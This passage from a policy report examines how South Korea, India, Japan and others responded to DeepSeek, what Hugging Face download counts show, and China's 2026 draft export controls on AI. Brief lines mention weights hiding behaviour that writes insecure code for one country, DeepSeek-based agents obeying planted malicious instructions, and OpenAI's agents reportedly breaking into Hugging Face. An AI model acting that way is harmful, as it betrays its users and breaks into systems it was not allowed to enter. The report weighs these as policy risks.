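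The new programme will spend about 3.9 trillion won on GPUs and 800 billion won on training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The table compares the GPU budget with two earlier figures. The middle row comes from the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The last column gives the cost per chip.

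| Korean government figure | GPUs | Cost | Cost per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate in February 2025, Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 800 billion won | 80 million won |
| Programme announced in July 2025 | 13,000 | 1.46 trillion won | 112 million won |
| Frontier programme for 2027, Nvidia Vera Rubin | 10,000 | 3.9 trillion won | 390 million won |

The three sums may not cover the same servers and other equipment, so the comparison is rough. Vera Rubin chips are also much faster than H100s. Still, the government would pay almost five times its 2025 estimate for the same number of chips, because it has to buy what its competitors will be using.

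Whether South Korea's $3.5 billion is enough depends on its aim. Companies that take part must match the state's investment, which would bring the total to about $7 billion. That is far below Leicht's estimate of $500 billion for a competitive model, so South Korea is not seriously trying to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI. Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training one of those costs roughly $200 million, which the public money alone would cover about 17 times.

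Money is therefore probably not the main obstacle to the more modest aim. The harder question is what South Korea would gain by matching models it can download. It would decide for itself when to release the next version, and its engineers would gain experience. But the Tony Blair Institute warned that national models soon fall behind, and the 2025 contest gives no reason to think South Korea is an exception.

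### India and the price of a model

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.25 billion. In August 2024 it asked cloud companies to offer GPUs that researchers, start-ups and public bodies could rent cheaply. This tender was therefore not a response to DeepSeek, although the government opened the financial bids on 22 January 2025, two days after R1 came out.

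On 30 January Vaishnaw announced the results and called for proposals to build Indian models. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) gives a total of 18,693 GPUs, almost twice the original target of 10,000, though its breakdown by chip type adds up to about 21,600. An hour on a high-end GPU would cost 150 rupees, or less than 100 rupees (about $1.15) after a 40% subsidy.

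DeepSeek featured heavily in the presentation. The ministry wrote that India now had about nine times as many GPUs as DeepSeek. That comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's roughly 2,000 chips were those used for a single training run, while India's were spread among several suppliers and many users. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips at once.

R1 encouraged Vaishnaw. "With algorithmic efficiency, we can create these models in a much shorter time frame," he said, according to a Mint report carried by Magzter. He expected several national models within eight to ten months and hoped one would be ready in six.

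His claim about cost holds up better than his comparison of GPUs. The 2.788 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 would cost under 280 million rupees at the subsidised price, about 0.27% of the mission's budget. Ten times that amount, to allow for the experiments and staff that DeepSeek left out, would still be less than 3%. But India would then have matched a model from December 2024. A leading open-weight model of 2026, at $200 million, would take about a sixth of the budget, which also covers applications and safety research.

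The Indian government offered developers grants, computing credits and, by agreement, equity investment. Their models had to be trained on Indian data and work in Indian languages and conditions, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). At the end of May 2025, Vaishnaw selected three more start-ups and announced that the shared pool had passed 34,000 GPUs, according to the ministry's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A later headline on the government's Digital India site mentions 12 companies using 38,000 GPUs at 65 rupees an hour, and a national language model planned for the end of 2025, slightly later than Vaishnaw's most cautious estimate.

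On the day in January that India promised its own models and offered to host DeepSeek's, the government also chose 18 applications to fund from more than 900 entries. The applications covered farming, learning disabilities and climate, and could run on either Indian models or DeepSeek's. Vaishnaw said the real impact of AI would come from industrial uses, such as monitoring oil rigs and predicting cyclones.

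### Japan and Singapore carry on

Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC, a programme that helps domestic developers pay for computing, in February 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek's release. Some of its money has since gone to adapting foreign models, including DeepSeek's V3, which Rakuten used for the model it released in March 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. DeepSeek's practical effect in Japan may therefore have been to give an existing programme better models to adapt.

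Singapore had reached a similar position on its own. The team behind SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, trained the first versions from scratch in 2023 but had moved to adapting Meta's and Google's models by the end of 2024. After DeepSeek's release, the team kept adapting existing models but switched to a different base model. Chatham House reports that Singapore focuses on training AI specialists and on specific uses such as finance and urban planning. It also works with Amazon's cloud business to spread AI among companies. As a city-state with limited resources, Singapore already had little reason to compete to build the largest model.

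### Britain, France and Canada

The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, the same day as the Korean ministry's plan. The British plan already included the twentyfold expansion of public computing by 2030 and a proposal for a unit to support British AI companies. In June the government gave that unit up to £500 million. Chatham House says Britain has also paid for scholarships and for recruiting specialists, and has considered changing its immigration rules. It also says that a single frontier laboratory founded in Britain could transform the country's prospects, which helps explain why officials work so hard to attract people and companies.

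France focused on data centres and energy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion in investment, most of it private. One of the projects is a campus that Chatham House expects to be Europe's largest. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, is helping to fund it, and Nvidia is also involved. France had planned the summit long before DeepSeek released R1, and the release can hardly have led investors to commit that much money in three weeks.

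Canada had announced a C$2 billion strategy for domestic computing in December 2024, including up to C$240 million for Cohere. Good free models create a problem for companies like Cohere and Mistral, because their customers can now get a Chinese alternative for nothing. These models also give governments a reason to help such companies, if officials think a trusted domestic supplier is worth paying for.

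### Where the money went

The same GPU can train, adapt or run a model, so a state's chip budget rarely shows how much it spent on inference. The last column in the table is therefore a judgement based on who received the support and what they were required to do with it.

| Country | Under way before R1 | Added or expanded later | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Computing centre, research into general-purpose AI | Model contest (2025), frontier programme (2027) | Training new models |
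| India | IndiaAI Mission, tender for GPUs | Call for national models, GPU pool up to 38,000 | Cheap computing for training, adapting and running models |
| Japan | GENIAC | New GENIAC models | Training and adapting models for Japanese |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | Versions on newer base models | Adapting models |
| Britain | Twentyfold computing expansion | Up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit | Public computing and support for companies |
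| France | Support for Mistral | Large data centres, mostly with private money | Computing and energy |
| Canada | C$2 billion computing strategy | Continued support for Cohere | Computing, partly for one developer |

Governments described inference least of all the purposes in their announcements, although a country that only wanted to use DeepSeek's models would have to pay for inference for years. Korean and Indian ministers emphasized new models far more, perhaps because a national model is easier to announce.

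### Whether DeepSeek turned governments towards adoption

There is some evidence that a free and capable model may persuade middle powers to stop chasing the frontier and put AI to use instead. India offered to host DeepSeek, Japanese developers built on it, and the Korean contest now has to serve industry. South Korea's February 2025 plan also included help for 100 specialised AI companies in manufacturing and a 3 trillion won fund for start-ups by 2027.

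South Korea and India, the two governments that responded most openly to DeepSeek, also started new model projects. R1 was cheap to build as well as free to use, and they reasoned that if DeepSeek could build such a model, perhaps LG or an Indian start-up could too. Adoption and training both grew, but in South Korea the funding for training grew much more. The frontier programme's 4.7 trillion won is more than 23 times the budget of the 2025 contest, though the contest's teams also received GPUs from other funds.

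The claim fits Singapore best, although Singapore had turned to adaptation before R1. It fits Britain and Canada poorly because both were already spending on computing that could serve either purpose. DeepSeek therefore probably changed what governments thought they could afford more than what they wanted.

Either lesson could be wrong. A government that relies on downloaded models assumes that someone will keep publishing them. A government that trains its own assumes that a less experienced team can match DeepSeek's low costs, and that the cost of keeping up won't rise too quickly. South Korea has had to revise the second assumption. In the summer of 2026 its ministry was still dividing a limited supply of GPUs among rival teams, and Ryu said there was growing agreement that it should concentrate on fewer teams.

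### After Mythos

In 2026, governments worried about losing access to advanced AI. Yadav reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations in April, that the White House then blocked a proposal to extend access to 120, and that no company outside the United States had publicly joined at the time he wrote. On 23 April, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank, the national payments company and the government's cyber response team. She told banks to share information about threats as they arose. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access.

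On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and warned, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". Singapore had decided against building a frontier model, but it still had to protect its banks from people who might get one.

In May and June the Korean ministry asked about ten experts from major AI companies whether its contest was still adequate, and they reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale. Ryu later said the reason was the pace of progress since Mythos. The discussions began before Washington's directive of 12 June, so the directive may have strengthened the case for more investment but can't have prompted it. In August, though, Ryu said that leading countries were increasingly treating AI models as national security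 assets.

On 20 July, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the government would develop a security-focused model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He also estimated that a frontier-class model would cost more than 3.5 trillion won. When the proposed budget appeared, it was a third higher than that. At the end of September, with the contest's future in doubt, Bae insisted that South Korea should pursue frontier AI and the existing project at the same time (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

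In Europe, the June shutdown reopened an old argument about depending on American technology, as Nachez describes in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*. Within days, Macron promised more money for the French industry. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) mentions that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. That article appeared a week after the directive, and agencies rarely choose a supplier so quickly, so those partnerships may have other causes.

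The Korean plan addresses only part of the danger that became clear in June. A national model would keep running if the United States cut off access to American ones, but the 10,000 GPUs for training it are made by Nvidia, and the United States controls their export too. In February 2025 the Korean government set a target of 50% for domestically produced AI chips by 2030. Until Korean chips can both train and run a frontier model, the programme will depend on the US government, whose decisions it is partly meant to guard against.

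## Whether open releases strengthen the releasing state or the adopters

The United States can pressure South Korea by withholding its next shipment of Nvidia chips. China cannot do the same with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall a copy that a foreign ministry has already stored. If China gains influence by giving models away, that influence has to build more gradually.

Open releases could strengthen the releasing state. Developers who learn on one family of models may build their tools around it and keep choosing it. A popular free model brings prestige to its home country and may bring customers to its developer's paid services. If enough people use it, its developer's technical choices may become standard. Chinese models may also carry Chinese censorship into software written in other countries.

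Adopters gain control because they can retrain the model, keep their data at home and go on using it through a shutdown like the one that hit Fable 5 in June 2026. They also save money. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a venture investor who said that Indian start-ups were cutting their AI costs by "an order of magnitude" with Chinese models. American companies benefit too. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*.

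A free model can benefit both the releasing state and the adopters. It gives China power over an adopter only if the adopter would find it hard to switch to another model, so the most useful evidence is about how easily adopters switch.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for the Takshashila Institution in India, offer five explanations for China's open releases, two of which differ on the cost. One is that distillation and efficient design make training so cheap that a company gives up little by publishing the weights. The other is that the cost may be high but China can afford it. Capital controls keep household savings in state banks, which can lend cheaply to favoured industries. Companies then overinvest, as they did in solar panels, and compete until prices approach zero. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with the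 Chinese internet regulator.

A third explanation is prestige. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that it earned his company respect. The Chinese state gains prestige too, but it doesn't seem to have planned DeepSeek's success. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the company had little or no direct state support, and that the premier invited Liang to a high-level meeting only after V3 had attracted attention.

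The remaining two explanations are commercial. Free models that are good enough for most work limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less money for the next model. Free models also create demand for things that Chinese companies sell, such as cloud computing and energy equipment. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the third quarter of 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who build on Qwen and pay Alibaba to host what they build. They don't show how much of the growth came from abroad, which is what matters for influence over other countries.

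In March 2024, before Moonshot had published any of its Kimi models, its founder Yang Zhilin said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, but that laggards might do so. In August 2025, after Moonshot released Kimi K2, he said that publishing the weights didn't help improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up that wants to build a legal assistant.

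Kotasthane and colleagues reject another common explanation, that Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve foreign users themselves. They point out that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and also releases the most models. The argument is reasonable, but Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max model closed in 2025, so a company with enough chips to serve its best model may be more inclined to keep it private. A shortage of chips could still matter to smaller developers such as Moonshot.

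If the motives are mostly commercial, cutting off foreign users would hurt the companies doing it. China dominates the manufacture of solar panels and has never restricted their export, because its manufacturers depend on foreign sales. Kotasthane and colleagues point out, however, that a solar panel keeps working at full strength if its supplier stops selling, while a model falls behind without new versions.

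### What download counts measure

Most of the public evidence on who uses open-weight models comes from download records on Hugging Face. China is ahead of the United States in recent counts, but its share ranges from 17% to 56% depending on the count.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads of models of every kind, including image generators. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked only about 1,500 leading language models. Hugging Face (2026) published its own estimate in March, and The Decoder printed a table that draws on the same project as Longpre's study. In the table below, the percentages for Lambert and Brand are their regional totals divided by the total for all three regions.

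| Source | What it counts | China | United States | France or Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created between August 2024 and August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | France 1.0% |
| The Decoder | Downloads in 2025 of models less than a year old | 44.2% | 27.9% | France 0.5% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads over the year to March 2026 | 41% | not given | not given |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Europe 8% |

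The researchers have to decide who gets credit for an adapted model. If a volunteer group compresses a Qwen model to fit on a laptop and a thousand people download that version, one method credits the volunteers and another credits Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues attribute 33.8% of downloads to users with no known affiliation, compared with 13.9% in The Decoder's table. The table probably counts adapted models under the original developer, which would explain much of the jump in China's share.

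None of these methods measures use directly. A bank that downloads a model once and offers it to 10,000 employees counts once, while an automatic testing program may fetch the same tiny model every night. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The most capable models can have few users. In late 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that in its first month it had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had in theirs. (CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency.)

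The shares also show where models come from, not where their users are. Hugging Face found that people tend to use models from their own region most, so some of China's lead may come from users in China. But the counts leave out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

China's lead in downloads comes largely from one company, Alibaba. By March 2026 its Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. The other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total of 723 million. If Alibaba changed its open-release policy, most of China's measured advantage would be at risk.

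A lead in open-weight models covers only the smaller part of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models account for 80% of all usage and 95% of revenue.

### What happened to earlier leaders

France once had the kind of lead that China has now. In Lambert and Brand's data, 58% of the new adaptations that developers published on Hugging Face in January 2024 were built on European models, mainly Mistral's. By February 2026 the figure was 4%. There is little sign that France gained any hold over the people who had built on Mistral's models, because they moved to other ones.

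Meta's Llama came next, and its share of new adaptations peaked at 44% in August 2024 before falling to 11%. Chinese laboratories based their early models on Llama and then overtook it. Releasing Llama probably did more to strengthen China than to give the United States control over Chinese AI. This is the best historical case that adopters gain more than the releasing state, at least when the adopters have skilled engineers.

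Users of hosted models move even faster. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, publishes monthly figures for its ten most used open-weight models. DeepSeek had up to 75.6% of their traffic in June 2025 and 31.1% the following January, when a Xiaomi model released in December had 27.2%. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's users aren't typical, but the figures show that some developers can change models within weeks.

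American companies can also win users back. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open-weight models as a strategic asset, and OpenAI released gpt-oss the next month. Lambert and Brand compare a new model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss model had 19 times as many after a week and 20 times as many after six months. DeepSeek's V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never matched the comparison model for their size, but Z.ai's next model, GLM-5, easily exceeded it.

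Qwen may prove harder to displace than Llama. It was the base for 69% of new adaptations in February 2026, and Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to wider adoption.

It is unclear how much foreign adopters contribute to this cycle. When a German manufacturer runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba gets none of its data. Alibaba can learn from adapted models and methods that people publish, but so can everyone else. Yang's remark that open release hadn't improved Moonshot's base model is also evidence against a strong version of the cycle. Luong's paper also describes a second cycle, in which factories and logistics companies generate data by using AI. That cycle should work mainly inside China, where Chinese companies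 have access to the data.

Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that developers aren't yet locked in. They would be if rewriting applications, retraining adapted models and moving to new hosts cost so much that they kept using the free models after those stopped being the best choice.

### National models built on Chinese ones

Rakuten AI 3.0, which is based on DeepSeek V3, was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, and Japan's GENIAC program partly funded it. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people discovered the DeepSeek base by inspecting the model's configuration files. Abeja, which also received GENIAC funding, built its model on Qwen. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION also has a version based on Qwen.

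These cases are better evidence of China's reach than download counts because they show governments paying for work that depends on Chinese weights. The Rakuten case also shows that a government may have trouble knowing which base model its money has built on if the developer doesn't clearly say so.

The SEA-LION and Rakuten models are weaker evidence of Chinese power over Singapore or Japan. The SEA-LION team has changed its approach twice since 2023. The computing for its larger Llama-based model would have cost only about $150,000, and if the team switches again, it can reuse the regional text it has collected. Rakuten's model is much bigger, but even $1.5 million would be a small sum for a company of its size.

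If Singapore moved SEA-LION off a Chinese base model, it might have to accept a weaker one, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Every ministry or company that uses SEA-LION would also have to spend staff time testing its software again. Still, replacing any important supplier brings similar difficulties.

Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's choice could also bring Southeast Asian customers to Alibaba's cloud. That would give Alibaba more lasting control than model downloads do, since it can close a cloud account but can't delete a downloaded model. Their suggestion is plausible, but confirming it would require figures on how many SEA-LION users become Alibaba customers.

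### Whether censorship travels with the weights

Chinese developers have to follow Chinese content rules to offer a model at home, and this shows in their models' answers. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The American government had an interest in this result. When it published the findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

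CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking is more informative because it compares languages. The testers asked politically sensitive questions and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the model agreed with. It agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A government in Mexico or Egypt therefore has less to worry about than one in Singapore, where many people speak Chinese. But the test covers only direct questions on chosen topics, so it could miss omissions in other uses, such as summarizing a history book.

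Retraining Chinese models doesn't necessarily remove their censorship. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy. But Meinhardt and colleagues note that researchers in several investigations removed censorship fairly easily.

The two findings are compatible. Training a model on Japanese business documents is unlikely to change its answers about Taiwan, but an engineer who wants to change those answers can write new ones and train the model on them. Refusals are probably the easiest to fix, because the model may already contain the information and have been trained not to give it. If the developer removed the facts from the training data, the engineer has to identify what is missing and train the model on it.

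A company that uses a Chinese model to process insurance claims may never encounter its censorship, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that many businesses don't consider censorship a reason to avoid Chinese models. It matters more for a school tutor or a news service. The tests show that Chinese censorship reaches other countries' software, but they don't measure whether the answers change readers' minds. The fear that it influences public opinion is therefore reasonable but lacks direct evidence.

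Kaffee and Longpre argue that popular open models, whatever country they come from, influence which cultural assumptions people build into their products. Chinese models differ because Chinese law requires their developers to follow the state's political line.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general attended. Xi Jinping announced the organisation at the city's annual AI conference, which he attended in person for the first time, and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

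The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in the 2010s. The bank mainly offered development finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models. The institute notes that WAICO's benefits, unlike the bank's loans, have already reached the recipients. This makes China look generous but gives it less leverage through the organisation, because Beijing can refuse a country its next loan but cannot withhold a model it has already released, such as Qwen.

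WAICO could still offer things that a country can't download. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that members might get help with fine-tuning, partnerships for computing power, or earlier access to evaluations. Homeland Security Newswire makes the more general point that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it.

China has promised less than its supporters may assume. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* finds no explicit commitment to open-source models in Xi's speech, the conference chair's statement or the announcement of WAICO. In *AI Under Heaven*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reads Xi's use of "open source" as vague enough to exclude the most advanced models if necessary.

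The training places may matter more than they seem to. In Ding's theory of how technology spreads, a country needs engineers who can put a technology to use. Someone who learns on Qwen in Shanghai is likely to go home and recommend Qwen. If the 29 founding countries shared 5,000 places equally, each would get about 170, which could make a difference in a country with few AI engineers. It would take years to find out whether the trainees keep using Chinese tools.

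A state may also gain influence by setting standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese ambition to set the rules for using AI, supported by strong models. China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. But a rule gives China influence abroad only if foreign regulators adopt it or foreign companies follow it, and WAICO is only a few months old.

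### What coercive use would look like

Coercion means threatening to withhold something unless another state changes its behaviour. Keeping a model closed to everyone, as Alibaba might, is an ordinary business decision, even if it hurts adopters. The warning signs of coercion are unequal treatment of countries, timing that matches a political dispute, and a return to normal after a concession. The table lists what each form of pressure would look like and how it would affect a state that runs its own copy of a model.

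| Form of pressure | What would show it | Effect on a state with its own copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding new models | Licences that exclude one country, or earlier release for WAICO members that support Beijing | Its model grows outdated |
| Cutting off hosted services | Chinese clouds suspending one country's accounts during a dispute | None, unless its copy runs on a Chinese cloud |
| Withdrawing support | Engineers, training places or chips arriving only after a vote or a policy change | Slower repairs and upgrades |
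| Hiding harmful behaviour in the weights | A model that reliably writes less secure code for one country's agencies | Direct harm until someone finds it |

Nobody appears to have documented China using a model in any of these ways. Meinhardt and colleagues found no verified evidence of deliberate back doors in advanced AI systems. CAISI did find that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Any attacker could exploit this serious weakness, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek put it there for Beijing.

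The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Beijing has little reason to threaten adopters while its companies are still trying to win them, and a private threat might never become public. The United States showed with Fable 5 that a government can shut foreigners out of a closed model overnight. China could order Moonshot or Alibaba to do the same with their hosted services, which many users of Chinese models rely on instead of running the weights themselves.

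A government can learn more about its dependence on Chinese models from an inventory of its own systems than from global download shares. It needs to know which services use a Chinese model, who hosts the model, and how long a replacement would take. An office that runs Qwen on its own servers and has tested a second model is hard to coerce. An office that uses Qwen through Alibaba's cloud and stores its records there would have much more to lose in a dispute.

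## Whether the supply of open weights will last

If every developer stopped publishing weights, a ministry that runs its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it with no loss in quality. But the ministry would fall further behind as better models appeared that it couldn't download.

### How a stored model ages

An open model that is four months behind the best closed one when open releases stop will be 16 months behind a year later. How much less it can do by then depends on how fast the best closed models improve. If the length of task that the best model can finish doubles every *D* months, a model that lags by *L* months can finish tasks only 1/2^(*L*/*D*) as long. If *D* is four, the best closed model can finish tasks twice as long as the open model can when releases stop, and 16 times as long a year later.

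| Time since the last release | Months behind | Shortfall if task length doubles every 4 months | Shortfall if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 6 months | 10 | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 year | 16 | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 2 years | 28 | 128-fold | 16-fold |

If the stored model can do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the best closed model goes in the first year from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take 128 hours, which is more than three working weeks. The stored model can still do its eight-hour tasks, so falling behind matters mainly in contests, such as the search for software flaws, where someone else has a newer model.

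The ministry can also improve the models it already has. Better tools helped hackers get more out of DeepSeek's models, and fine-tuning and better tools could do the same for a government. If this work were worth six months of progress, the shortfall after a year would be 5.7-fold instead of 16-fold. But that would be a one-time gain, while the leaders would keep improving.

Delaying new releases does much less damage than stopping them. If a government held back every new model for two weeks, the lag would rise from 4 months to about 4.5 and stay there, and the shortfall would grow from 2-fold to 2.2-fold. A six-month delay would raise the shortfall to 5.7-fold. The difference between a delay and a stop matters because most of the evidence about China's plans concerns delays and conditions.

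### Beijing's talks with its developers

The first sign of a change came in the summer of 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July carried by The Straits Times, describes meetings led by the commerce ministry over the previous month between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the talks covered limits on overseas access to both closed and more open models, and that the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

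Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against China. Reuters also reported that Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in May, which hints at what controls might look like. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

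Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States had, that they are too dangerous to release.

Nine days after both reports, Xi Jinping told the AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and many people thought this settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, instead reads the speech as evidence that the government wants both open source and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Xi's wording comes from a 2017 plan that predates today's language models, and his next point was about security and control.

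### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N, counts six AI technologies that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. Beijing has used the list in a dispute before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

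A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

The licence would cover the weights and also the source code, the design, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

The operations threshold, which matches California's, wouldn't cover any Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models had already passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

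The two thresholds give such different results because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts designs. MiniMax's M4, announced on 3 December, has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so MiniMax would have to train M4 on about 250 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 17 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

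The top-ten condition is the hardest to avoid and to interpret. It can apply to overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* gives the example of DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer isn't a model, but it supports DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was then the most used model on OpenRouter. If the ministry accepts OpenRouter's ranking, DeepInfer might need a licence too.

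Reports also disagree about how the conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. ChinaTalk and JT&N, which examined the draft more closely, treat important data as a separate reason a model would need a licence. Their reading is probably right, and under it the rules would cover many more models.

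An outright ban would apply to AI that can write and adapt malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry offers easier licensing only for restricted technology, not banned technology, so a developer couldn't get a licence to publish a model that crossed the hacking thresholds. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to weaken the model's hacking skills before release.

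### Which routes abroad stay open

*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reproduces the commerce ministry's answers to questions about the draft. In them, the ministry treats the same restricted model differently depending on how a foreign user gets it.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through the developer's app, website or interface for other programs | No licence |
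| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| By using weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence for the developer |
| On a cloud that the Chinese developer runs abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| As a private copy for the user's own servers | Ordinary licence |

A foreign government could most easily get access to services that the Chinese company can monitor and switch off, and would face the most paperwork to get a private copy that it could control. A government that values open weights for the independence they give it should care more about the last row than about the ministry's promise that most AI technology can still leave China freely.

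The ministry says developers of open releases will basically be able to export as soon as they file. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A two-week wait would hardly matter to most users, but officials could also use the system to delay or block a release. Colville recalls that China disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

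The ministry also promises extra help with exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the new organisation based in Shanghai. If the final rules include that promise, how easily a country gets a restricted model could depend on whether it is a member. This would treat countries unequally, though only mildly, and give Beijing a benefit it could withdraw in a dispute.

Under an interim rule in force since 16 October, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with such a rule. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which may include open releases. On 22 October a state media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government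 had an interest in publicising this, but the account suggests that registration was quick for at least two companies.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin still called the scope of the controls unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). No final list appears to have been published by early December. ChinaTalk expected the wait to encourage releases, because the controls would not cover anything a company had already made public.

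### What developers did while they waited

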